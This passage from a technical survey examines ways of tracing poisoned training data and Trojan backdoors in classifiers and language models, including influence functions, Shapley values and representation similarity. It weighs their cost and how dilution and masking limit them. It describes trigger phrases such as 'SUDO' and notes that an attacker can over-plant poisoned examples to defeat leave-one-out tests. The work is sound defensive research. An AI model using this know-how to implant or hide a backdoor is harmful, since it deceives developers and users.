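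Later tracing methods have the same requirement. *Poison Forensics* (2021) starts with an input that sets off the misclassification and looks for the training examples responsible. An owner with records of where the data came from might then be able to identify who supplied the poison. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) extends this kind of investigation to models that many participants train together. It reports that the 2021 method works less well when the training data is unbalanced.

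Methods for language models still need an observed failure to start from. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,000 instruction-response examples, 5% of which were poisoned. The poisoned examples had the trigger "TY" at the start of the instruction and a response with altered sentiment. Starting from prompts that set off the Trojan, the paper's method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, even though they were very similar to the clean ones. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents a tool that traces malicious code written by a code-completion model back to the model's fine-tuning examples.

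These methods can help a developer clean up after an incident and avoid using the same data again. But the attacker decides when to use the trigger, and the first triggered input may do the damage. The defender may also miss it, since a wrong output looks like any other mistake unless someone investigates.

### When the label is correct

PS treats an example's label as the possible cause of the failure. This works well when an attacker has labelled a negative review as positive. If the defender has seen the triggered failure, PS can measure whether that label helps cause it, and a person who reads the review will see that the label is wrong.

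In a clean-label attack, a poisoned example already has the correct label, so calculating its PS means starting from alternative worlds where the label is always wrong and then restoring the correct one. The example may still get a high score, because its content and label together push the model towards the attacker's output. But someone who checks the label will find nothing to correct, and flipping it automatically, as Chakarov and colleagues did in their experiments, would add a wrong label to the dataset.

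The defender could delete high-scoring examples instead of correcting them. This would also remove some clean examples, since a clean, correctly labelled example can push the model towards the wrong answer on the failing input. A more thorough change would treat the example's presence as the cause, so that the alternative worlds differ in which examples they include. The test would then no longer depend on labels being wrong, but it would need a new approximation to replace Psi's formulas, and the defender would still have to see the failure first.

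Most of the documents used to train a language model have no separate label. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so there is no equivalent of switching a review from positive to negative. Fine-tuning data is somewhat closer to labeled data, because each example pairs a prompt with a response, but a response can differ from the original in countless ways. Anyone applying PS to it would have to decide which alternative responses to consider and how likely each one is.

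## The computing cost of testing every example

The published versions of RONI and PS use small samples and approximations to keep repeated training practical. The argument that per-example tests can't scale applies to tests without these shortcuts. Measuring an example's leave-one-out effect exactly requires training the full model without that example, so testing every example takes at least one training run per example.

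Some models don't need to be retrained to remove the effect of one example. The spam filter SpamBayes stores word counts, so a defender could subtract an email from the counts and get exactly the filter that training without it would have produced. In a neural network, each example changes the weights slightly, which changes the effect of every later example, so in general the only exact way to remove an example's effect is to train again without it.

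### One training run per example

Suppose a dataset has N examples and a full training run on them takes time T(N). The defender trains once on everything and then N more times with one example missing. Leaving out one example barely shortens a run, so

total time ≈ N × T(N).

If training time is proportional to the number of examples N, then one run takes T(N) = aN for some constant a, and the N runs take aN² in total. Doubling the dataset doubles both the number of runs and the length of each, so the test takes four times as long.

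The figures below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a model trains on 50,000 examples in one minute and that the defender uses the same model for every dataset size.

| Examples | One training run | One run per example |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 minute | 35 days |
| 1.28 million | 26 minutes | 62 years |
| 968 million (the size of RefinedWeb) | 13 days | 36 million years |

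In practice, developers train larger models on larger datasets, so T(N) grows faster than N. If the number of weights grew in proportion to the number of examples, one run would take time proportional to N², and the whole test would take time proportional to N³.

The runs don't depend on one another, so a defender with 50,000 machines could do the first job in a minute. The total computing time would still be 35 days, or 62 years for 1.28 million examples. For a large language model, a single training run can occupy thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of this work, so the defender would need a separate cluster for each document to run all the tests at once.

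The defender may also need to average over many runs per example to reduce the noise from random training. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing single examples from a set of 1,024 short texts. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, and averaged over 50 random seeds. Testing only 50 of the texts took 2,550 training runs, and testing all 1,024 in the same way would take 51,250.

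*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, shows how much computing retraining takes on a somewhat larger scale. Training its 275 models took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs, with a median of 23 hours per model. Most of the models were trained on data with thousands of sentences removed at once. Removing a million sentences one at a time, and training a new model for each, would take about 23 million GPU-hours at 23 hours per model.

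### Why Shapley values cost more

A leave-one-out test can miss redundant causes, such as the mislabelled cars. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging an example's effect over smaller datasets as well. If we add the examples one at a time and retrain after each addition, an example's Shapley value is the change in m when we add it, averaged over every possible order.

For instance, suppose a dataset contains two identical poisoned examples, and either is enough to make the model fail. Removing just one doesn't prevent the failure, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But when examples are added one at a time, the first of the two causes the failure and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of half a failure.

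Calculating exact Shapley values requires the value of m for every subset of the data, which takes 2ᴺ training runs. For 20 examples that is about a million runs, and each additional example doubles the number. The exact calculation is therefore impractical even for datasets on which leave-one-out retraining would be slow but feasible. A defender can instead sample some of the orders in which examples are added to the training set, but even one order takes N training runs.

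### Estimating the effect without retraining

These totals apply only if the defender actually retrains the model. Since Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, researchers have developed ways to estimate the results of retraining without doing it.

An influence function starts from a model that has finished training. Let z be a training example and q a query, meaning an input, or a set of inputs, on which the defender wants to know the model's behaviour. The usual measure of behaviour is the loss, a number that is higher when the model's output is worse. The estimate is

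change in the loss on q if z is removed ≈ (1/N) × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

- g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight changes.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they move before the other examples stop them.
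- g_q is the gradient of the loss on q. The superscript T means that the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

At the end of training, the gradients from all the examples sum to zero. Removing z takes g_z out of that sum, and the weights move by roughly H⁻¹g_z / N until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. Multiplying this movement by g_q gives the change in the loss on the query.

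The formula's predictions can be close to the true changes, as in a model with a single weight w that estimates the average of 100 numbers. Suppose that its loss on a number x is (w − x)²/2. If the average is 5, training ends at w = 5. For an example with the value 15, g_z is 5 − 15 = −10 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the example changes w by −0.1. The true change is −10/99, or about −0.101. For a query with the value 4, the predicted change in the loss is −0.1 and the true change is about −0.096.

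The estimate is this accurate because the loss is a simple bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested the approximation on a simple classifier of clothing images whose loss has a single lowest point, so they could calculate the true answers. The estimated ranking of examples became less accurate as they made larger changes to an example's weight in training.

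They also found that different definitions of influence can disagree even without any approximation error. Ranking examples by the effect of one extra training step gave almost unrelated results to ranking them by letting the model settle fully after a tiny change. A defender who uses a fast score instead of retraining may therefore be measuring something other than the leave-one-out effect.

### Shrinking the Hessian and the gradients

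The formula replaces N training runs with N gradients. Computing one example's gradient takes about as much arithmetic as training on that example once, so computing all N takes about as much as one pass of training over the dataset. The total arithmetic is therefore proportional to N rather than N².

The other parts of the formula are harder to handle. For GPT-2 small, the Hessian has 124 million rows and as many columns, so at four bytes per entry it would fill about 61 petabytes. A single gradient takes up about 500 megabytes, so storing the gradients of the 232,585 text sequences in one of Li, Le and colleagues' experiments would take about 115 terabytes. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) groups the methods for avoiding this into three kinds: approximating the Hessian, projecting the gradients into fewer dimensions, and following the model through training.

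EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. It uses full gradients but doesn't store them, so it has to recompute every training gradient for each new batch of queries. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used it to score training sentences in 190 GPU-hours, compared with the 5,700 for its retrained models, though the two figures are for different types of GPU.

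TRAK, a 2023 method by Park and colleagues, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This random projection approximately preserves how closely two gradients align, and the defender can store the short versions and reuse them for later queries. To reduce noise, TRAK averages over k trained models, so it needs k gradients for each training example and k for each query. Its successor LoGRA projects each layer's gradient separately, which takes less memory.

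LoRIF, by Li, Le and colleagues, compresses these projected gradients further. For one layer, a projected gradient might be a 96-by-96 table of 9,216 numbers. LoRIF approximates the table as the product of one column and one row, which takes only 192 numbers. It also keeps only the most important directions of the Hessian. Both steps discard information, but they let the defender start with a larger projection, which more than makes up for the loss in several of the experiments.

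Researchers often use the linear datamodeling score to compare such methods with real retraining. They train models on random subsets of the data, add up the influence estimates of the examples in each subset, and check whether these totals rank the subsets in the same order as the retrained models' losses on a query. A score of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Li, Le and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half the data, and trained five models on each. The table shows some of their results for GPT-2 small on one H200 GPU, with 487 queries.

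| Method | Preparation | Storage per training sequence | Time for all queries | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 7 hours | None | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, large projection | 37 minutes | 2.5 MiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoGRA, small projection | 16 minutes | 0.16 MiB | 16 seconds | 0.14 |
| LoRIF, high storage | 6 hours | 2.3 MiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, low storage | 18 minutes | 0.02 MiB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |

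Each sequence has 512 tokens, or about two kilobytes of text, so a stored gradient in the high-storage settings is more than a thousand times as large as the text it was computed from. With the large projection, LoGRA spent 96% of its query time loading gradients rather than calculating with them.

The scores in the last column come from removing many examples together. The experiment that removed single texts is a fairer test for a per-example defence. In that experiment, LoRIF's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGRA's had 0.36. Both correlations are well above chance, but a defender who relied on these estimates would often put two examples in the wrong order.

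### Following the model through training

The third kind of method uses gradients from several points in training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from what happens when a model takes one training step on z. The step moves the weights by −η g_z, where η is the learning rate, and therefore lowers the loss on q by about η g_qᵀ g_z. TracIn adds up this quantity over a number of saved copies of the model:

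score(z, q) = η₁ g_qᵀ g_z (first copy) + η₂ g_qᵀ g_z (second copy) + …

This method doesn't use a Hessian, but k saved copies of the model require k gradients for every example, plus storage for the copies. The simplest version takes the dot product of the gradients at the final copy only. In Li, Le and colleagues' comparison, this version scored 0.06 for agreement with retraining, while a LoGRA setting that used the same amount of storage scored 0.31, so the Hessian seems to be worth the extra computation.

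Gradient similarity is still popular because it is simple. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used it to look for unsafe examples among about 41,600 ordinary chat examples, after shortening each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

Shapley values also take less computation when a method follows a single training run. *GRASP* (2026) credits this reduction to In-Run Data Shapley, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues. If one training step changes the loss on the query by approximately the sum of its examples' separate contributions, each example contributes the same amount whichever others are present. Its Shapley value, the average over all orders, then equals that contribution, which is the same product of gradients as in TracIn. The method adds up these values during training, so it only has to keep one running total per example.

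*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead as low when the target is fixed. But the defender must choose the target before training and can't score the examples against a triggered input found later. The values also describe the run that took place, not what would happen if the defender retrained without the example, so a high score doesn't guarantee a large leave-one-out effect.

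### Differentiating through the whole training run

The methods so far take little compute but agree only loosely with retraining. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) showed that much closer agreement is possible. It gives every training example a weight of 1, where a weight of 0 would leave the example out. The final loss on a query is then a function of these N weights, and MAGIC calculates how fast the loss changes as each weight changes.

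Training a network already involves a calculation of this kind, in which a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every parameter at once. MAGIC makes a backward pass through the entire training run:

1. Start with the gradient of the query's loss in the finished model.
2. Go back one training step, recovering the model as it was at that point and the batch of examples it trained on.
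3. Calculate how much each example in the batch affected the query's loss through that step.
4. Work out how the loss depends on the model as it was before the step, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's contributions.

Storing every intermediate model would take too much space, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the rest. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, one query took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. Exact leave-one-out retraining of the same classifier would take three to six months.

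Ilyas and Engstrom then removed random sets containing 1% of the training data and retrained. For the image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of removed data rose to 20%, because it approximates a curved function with a straight line, but this is a minor problem for a test that removes one example at a time.

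These correlations are not comparable with the ones for LoRIF. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial weights and the order of the data, so they were predicting how one specific run would have changed. EK-FAC and TRAK estimate the average over many runs, which puts them at a disadvantage in this test. To get an average from MAGIC, the defender would have to repeat the full calculation for each of several seeds.

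MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not cause a large change in its influence. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that whether the results are valid depends on the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom often achieved smoothness by first training for a few hundred steps and treating the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of anything the model learned in those steps.

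Each query needs its own backward pass through training, so 1,000 queries would take as much computing as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computing needed by measuring well-chosen mixtures of queries and using the results to estimate the influence on each query. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, their two algorithms did better than the alternatives they tested with the same number of passes.

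A full-scale version of RONI needs only one query, because the defender can use the average loss on the whole trusted set. For the illustrative 1.28 million examples, this takes three to five times as long as training, or about one to two hours instead of 62 years. The loss has to stand in for accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of stand-in can change the ranking considerably. For a model that trains smoothly, MAGIC removes the need for N × T(N) computation, but RONI would still miss Trojans.

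### The size of the datasets tested so far

Li, Le and colleagues ran their largest test of a reusable influence index on Apertus-70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and the 3.8 million examples of its fine-tuning data, each cut to 512 tokens. The test used two H200 GPUs, and they describe it as the first demonstration at this scale that doesn't recompute the training gradients for each batch of queries.

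| | OLMo-3-7B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 2.2 million | 3.8 million |
| Maximum tokens per example | 1,024 | 512 |
| GPUs for computing gradients | One H200 | Two H200s |
| Preparation time | 72 hours | 200 hours |
| Gradient storage | 647 GiB | 1,335 GiB |
| Time for 1,000 queries | 470 seconds | 844 seconds |

Computing and storing gradients took 195 of the 200 hours for Apertus-70B. This works out to about 0.37 GPU-seconds and 0.36 MiB of storage per example.

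Checking how well these scores agree with retraining would require training a 70-billion-parameter model hundreds of times, which is infeasible. Li, Le and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much more probable the query text became. The examples LoRIF selected raised the probability more than those LoGRA selected. This shows that LoRIF finds examples from which the model can learn something relevant to the query, but it doesn't show that removing them from the original training data would have changed the model.

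Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than the corpora used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. *GRASP* describes TrackStar, a projection method by Chang and colleagues, as tracing at pretraining scale, so tracing is not limited to 3.8 million examples. *STRIDE* (2026) estimates influence from the effects of perturbing subsets of the data. In a test using a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion tokens of pretraining data, it scored 500 queries in 9.9 hours. *STRIDE* reports that LoGRA couldn't feasibly complete the same task, and estimates LoGRA's running time from its speed on a few thousand examples.

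Many researchers have far less computing power. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained small models on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and still searched only a sample of the base corpus for influential examples. It used a single random seed because it lacked the computing power for more.

One way to go faster is to train a small model to imitate the scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computed gradient similarities for a sample of examples and trained a compact text encoder to predict them. With a target model of one billion parameters, LESS, an established gradient method, took 4,801 seconds to score 10,000 examples, or about half a second each. Influcoder took 126 seconds, plus about four minutes of setup. However, its accuracy drops sharply on data unlike the data it learned from, which is a serious weakness in a defence because an attacker controls what the poisoned examples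 look like.

### A linear cost with a large constant

Part of the scalability argument is out of date, because a defender no longer needs N full training runs. Estimating every example's influence on one query now takes between one pass over the data and a few training runs. In either case, the compute per example stays the same as the dataset grows, provided the model doesn't grow too.

Computing the gradients for all 6.4 billion documents in TxT360-CC would take about 660,000 GPU-hours if each document took as much work as an Apertus-70B example. That is 75 years on one GPU, or four weeks on a thousand. This is a rough projection from a fine-tuning experiment, and documents longer than 512 tokens would need more computation. An organisation that can afford to train a 70-billion-parameter model on such a corpus could also afford to compute the gradients, which takes about as much arithmetic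 as one more pass of training.

The stored gradients would fill about 2.4 petabytes, and answering a batch of queries would mean reading all of them. A defender with only one query can avoid storing them by computing each gradient, comparing it with the query's, and discarding it. When queries come later, as they do when an owner investigates a model's strange outputs, the owner needs either the stored gradients or another pass over the data to recompute them.

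Matlin and colleagues argue that the compute counted for choosing data by influence should include all indexing, scoring, follow-up experiments and training. For a defender, this includes a second training run, which the running times above leave out. Influence estimates require a model that has already trained on the suspect data, so a defender who finds poisoned examples must delete them and retrain to get a clean model. The old gradients were computed on the old model, so checking the new one in the same way requires another full pass.

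## Why one example's effect is too small to measure

Even if a defender had enough computing power to retrain the model without each example in turn, the results might not show which examples are poisoned. One cause is dilution, where a single example among many usually has too little effect to distinguish from the randomness of training. The other is masking, where an attacker plants more poisoned examples than the Trojan needs, so removing any one of them leaves the Trojan intact.

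### Dilution

Training usually minimises the average loss over all N examples, so each example has a weight of 1/N. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) therefore imitates leaving an example out by subtracting 1/N times its loss from the training objective. In a dataset ten times as large, the same example has a tenth of the weight and, on average, roughly a tenth of the effect.

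Shapley values make this more exact. They add up to the difference in accuracy between the fully trained model and an untrained one, so their average is that difference divided by N. Without poisoning, Dai and Chen's film-review classifier was 84.5% accurate, and guessing would be about 50% accurate, so each of its 10,000 training reviews contributed about 0.0035 percentage points on average. The average leave-one-out effect is probably smaller, since adding one review to 9,999 others changes a model little. For the 968 million documents in RefinedWeb, the average Shapley value for any accuracy measure is at most about a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

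### Noise from retraining

Training twice on the same data produces two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats a dataset as producing a distribution of models, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. A defender can only sample from the two distributions, by training some models with the example and some without it, and compare the samples.

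The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of training runs needed in each arm, meaning with the example and without it:

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / δ².

- σ is the standard deviation of the result between runs that differ only in their random seed.
- δ is the effect the defender wants to detect.
- z_α depends on the false alarm rate. For a one-sided test at 5%, it is 1.645.
- z_β depends on the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For 90%, it is 1.282.

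As an illustration, suppose that accuracy varies by 0.2 percentage points between seeds and that removing one example changes it by 0.002 points, which is a fifth of one error on 10,000 test inputs. Then

n = 2 × 0.2² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.002² ≈ 171,000.

The defender can reuse the 171,000 runs on the full dataset for every test, but needs another 171,000 for each suspected example. If the effect shrinks as 1/N, where N is the size of the dataset, and the noise stays the same, the number of runs needed per arm grows as N². A dataset ten times as large would then need about 17 million runs per arm.

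Researchers usually average over far fewer runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives five as an example of common practice. Averaging over five runs would reduce the noise in this illustration from 0.2 points to 0.09. The paper also notes that all queries share the same training run, so their errors are correlated. Testing each model on more inputs therefore won't average the training noise away.

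Pairing the runs can greatly reduce the number needed. When Li, Le and colleagues measured the effects of removing single texts, both models in a pair started with the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order, except that one model saw seven texts instead of eight in one batch. If the results within a pair have a correlation of ρ, the defender needs (1 − ρ) times as many runs as without pairing. A correlation of 0.99 would reduce 171,000 runs to about 1,700. Large networks probably do not stay that similar, because each training step builds on the one before and a small early difference can grow.

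Fixing the seed, as MAGIC does, removes the noise, but the example's measured effect might differ with another seed. The attacker's Trojan has to work whichever seed the developer uses.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often noise hides the effect of a single training image. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits from three classes, and others on 500 photographs from ten classes. For every training image, they compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it, taking five late checkpoints from each of ten runs. They tested whether the image had a significant effect on the loss for each test image. The table gives the average p-value, which would be about 0.5 for a well-calibrated test if the training images had no effect.

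| Training data | Random initial weights | Random batches only |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

For the photographs, the typical effect was indistinguishable from noise, even though each image made up 1/500 of the training data. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test images with a stable effect in every experiment, but these were rare. They recommend using attribution methods only where such a strong effect is likely.

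### Masking

With unlimited computing, a defender could overcome dilution by running more tests. No number of leave-one-out tests would overcome masking.

Consider a hypothetical attack with 250 poisoned examples, each pairing the trigger with a wrong label. The Trojan works perfectly if at least 100 of them remain in the dataset, and otherwise doesn't work at all. Assume that the defender knows the trigger and can measure the Trojan without any noise. If the defender removes one poisoned example and retrains, the other 249 keep the Trojan working, so the leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. The same is true for each of the 250, so this test can't distinguish them from harmless examples. To see any change, the defender would have to remove at least 151 of them together.

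Shapley values do distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. When the defender adds examples in a random order, the Trojan appears with the hundredth poisoned example. Each of the 250 poisoned examples is equally likely to be the hundredth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/250, while every clean example has a value of zero. But each order credits only one poisoned example, so it would take about 1,500 random orders, on average, to credit all 250 at least once, and every order requires many training runs.

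The probability of sufficiency would also be high. Suppose that the alternative worlds flip each label independently with a probability of 0.1, and take a world in which one particular poisoned example has the other label. The Trojan is absent if at most 99 of the other 249 poisoned labels are intact, and restoring the example's label brings it back if exactly 99 are intact. So

PS = Pr(exactly 99 of 249 intact) / Pr(at most 99 of 249 intact) ≈ 0.93.

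The ratio is close to 1 because a world with 98 intact labels is only about 7% as likely as one with 99.

However, the defender would never see such a world. With a flip probability of 0.1, about 25 of the 249 labels flip on average, and the defender needs at least 150 to flip. There are about 2.4 × 10⁷¹ ways to choose which 99 stay intact, so

Pr(exactly 99 intact) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁷¹ × 0.9⁹⁹ × 0.1¹⁵⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸⁴.

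Including the worlds with fewer intact labels brings the total probability to about 8 × 10⁻⁸⁴. A computer that had sampled a billion worlds a second since the Big Bang would have sampled only about 4 × 10²⁶. In practice, the failure would be present in every world the defender sampled, so the defender would have no data from which to estimate PS.

Flipping more labels doesn't solve the problem. With a flip probability of 0.6, the Trojan would be absent from about half of the worlds, but the PS of a poisoned example would fall to about 0.10. Flipping the clean labels at the same rate would make 60% of them wrong, and the model would no longer learn its ordinary task.

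### Searching for poisoned examples by influence

Researchers have tested whether influence estimates can find poisoned examples despite these problems. In most tests, the defender starts with an input that set off the Trojan and ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on the model's output. A common measure of success is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). It is 1 if every poisoned example ranks above every clean one, and about equal to the fraction of training examples that are poisoned if the ranking is random.

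In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested four influence methods on a task that should have been easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, then trained 30 networks to tell the two classes apart. These networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, while networks trained without the zeros were close to guessing. Yet for a new zero, none of the methods consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions, one of the four, ranked frogs highest.

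Hammoudeh and Lowd traced this to what they call a low-loss penalty. All four methods multiply by a quantity that is small when the model already fits the training example well. The zeros look alike and have the same label, so the network learns them quickly as a group, and the loss on each becomes tiny. This resembles masking, because each zero seems unimportant once the network has learned the same thing from the others.

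Their remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length before comparing them. The score then depends on whether two gradients point in the same direction, so an example with a small gradient can still rank highly. They called the TracIn-based version gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). In the experiment with the zeros, renormalisation multiplied the AUPRC by up to 25.

GAS and a variant that rescales each layer separately were then tested on four published attacks, two with triggers and two without. Both methods found the poisoned examples almost perfectly in a speech-recognition Trojan and in a triggerless attack on a text classifier with 125 million weights, where only 50 of about 67,000 examples were poisoned. In the two image attacks, they found most of the poisoned examples.

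Hammoudeh and Lowd also used GAS to look for the attacked input by scanning a set of inputs for any with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. The defender doesn't need to know in advance which output is wrong, but the set must include an input with the trigger.

### Results for language models

Later tests on language models were less encouraging for gradient methods. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on data in which phrases such as "sudo mode" triggered harmful answers. They tested three gradient methods against representation similarity, which compares the model's activations on two texts. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked example had the same trigger as the query.

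| Different triggers in the data | Gradient methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–82% | 100% |
| 3 | 31–52% | 100% |
| 5 | 16–43% | 96–100% |

The paper gives three explanations. For large models, the usual approximations make the inverse Hessian almost equivalent to multiplying by a constant, so it adds little to plain gradient similarity. The theory also requires fine-tuning to have converged, and it is unclear when that has happened. Finally, a change in a model's weights may be a poor guide to the change in its behaviour. Fine-tuning one of the models on benign data and on harmful data moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.24 percentage points with the benign data and by 90.71 with the harmful data.

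The gap was even wider in the experiment from *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, where 5% of the instruction examples were poisoned. Across three models, the gradient methods had AUPRCs between 0.04 and 0.11, while a random ranking would score about 0.05. The paper's own method, RepT, scored 1.00. RepT combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to that state at the start of the response, and looks for training examples with a similar combination. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* argues that an example's effect is spread thinly over billions of weights, while the internal state is a more compact signal. It also found that short responses tend to have large gradients, which can distort a ranking regardless of what the responses contain.

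These tests count a method as successful if it finds the examples that the researchers poisoned, whether or not each one has a measurable effect. If the poisoned examples mask one another, a perfect measurement of leave-one-out effects would fail the test. A method such as RepT can pass by finding training examples that the model represents similarly to the failing input. This is useful to a defender, but it doesn't show that the method measured the effect of any single example.

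Representation similarity can also mislead by flagging harmless examples that contain the trigger phrase. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase appeared with a particular context and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger phrase in a different context and the right answer. Representation similarity had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.49, and it placed 21% of the harmless trigger examples among the examples it ranked most suspicious, compared with 10% for random selection.

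TracIn did much better in this experiment, but only with a suitable measure of behaviour. Its average AUPRC over three training seeds was:

- 0.10 when the query was the loss on the explanation before the answer, about the same as random selection
- 0.48 when the query was the loss averaged over the whole response, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between seeds
- 0.87 when the query was the model's raw score for the answer itself, with a standard deviation of 0.03

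The poisoned examples had correct explanations and a wrong answer at the end, so averaging over the whole response diluted the effect of the wrong answer. After the researchers removed the 10% of examples that ranked highest by the answer score and retrained, the Trojan's success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing every poisoned example lowered it to 5.0%.

This result suggests that the earlier tests may have made gradient methods look worse than they are, because they usually used loss as the query. But three other gradient methods had AUPRCs of at most 0.22 with any of the measures, and TracIn's best score fell to 0.46 on a Llama model that had learned the Trojan less well. All three language-model papers also come from the same research group and use fine-tuning sets of at most a few thousand examples, so they provide little evidence about finding poison in a pretraining corpus.

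### When a poisoned example stands out

The dilution argument is about average examples, so it may not hold for the unusual ones an attacker plants. Hammoudeh and Lowd reason that if a few poisoned examples can change a model's output, those examples must be highly influential. This is true of the group, but whether it is true of each example depends on what the defender measures and how many poisoned examples there are.

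As with RONI, the measurement has to involve the trigger, because a poisoned example has little influence on clean inputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use this separation to catch triggered inputs at run time. They slightly perturb the model's weights and flag inputs whose losses don't rise and fall with the losses on trusted examples.

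One example can have a fairly large effect on triggered inputs. In Dai and Chen's experiment with the five-word trigger, going from 50 to 100 poisoned reviews raised the Trojan's success rate by about 0.49 percentage points per review, about 140 times the average review's contribution to ordinary accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the success rate varies by 2 points between seeds. By the run-count formula, detecting the effect would then take about 290 runs per arm, far fewer than 171,000 but still a lot of training for one review.

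The effect of each poisoned review then shrinks as their number grows. Going from 100 to 200 poisoned reviews added only about 0.15 points per review, and detecting that would take about 3,100 runs per arm. Once the success rate is close to 100%, adding more poisoned reviews or removing one barely changes it.

A leave-one-out test detects a poisoned example most easily when the attacker has planted barely enough of them for the Trojan to work and the defender already has an input that triggers it. The attacker chooses how many to plant, and can weaken the test by planting more than the Trojan needs.

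## Few poisoned examples, many false alarms

The third premise of the case against per-example tests is that poisoned examples become rarer and false alarms more numerous as datasets grow. A test that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents will flag ten times as many in a corpus ten times as large. But poisoned examples become rarer only if attackers don't need to add more of them to a larger dataset. Until 2025, research on poisoning pretraining data generally assumed that they did, and described attacks by the fraction of the data that was poisoned.

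### The number of documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard dataset had 20 tokens per parameter, and some models of the two smallest sizes trained on half or double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

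Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

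In a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. These documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. Charts published by Anthropic show that the Trojan began to work in the two largest models after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

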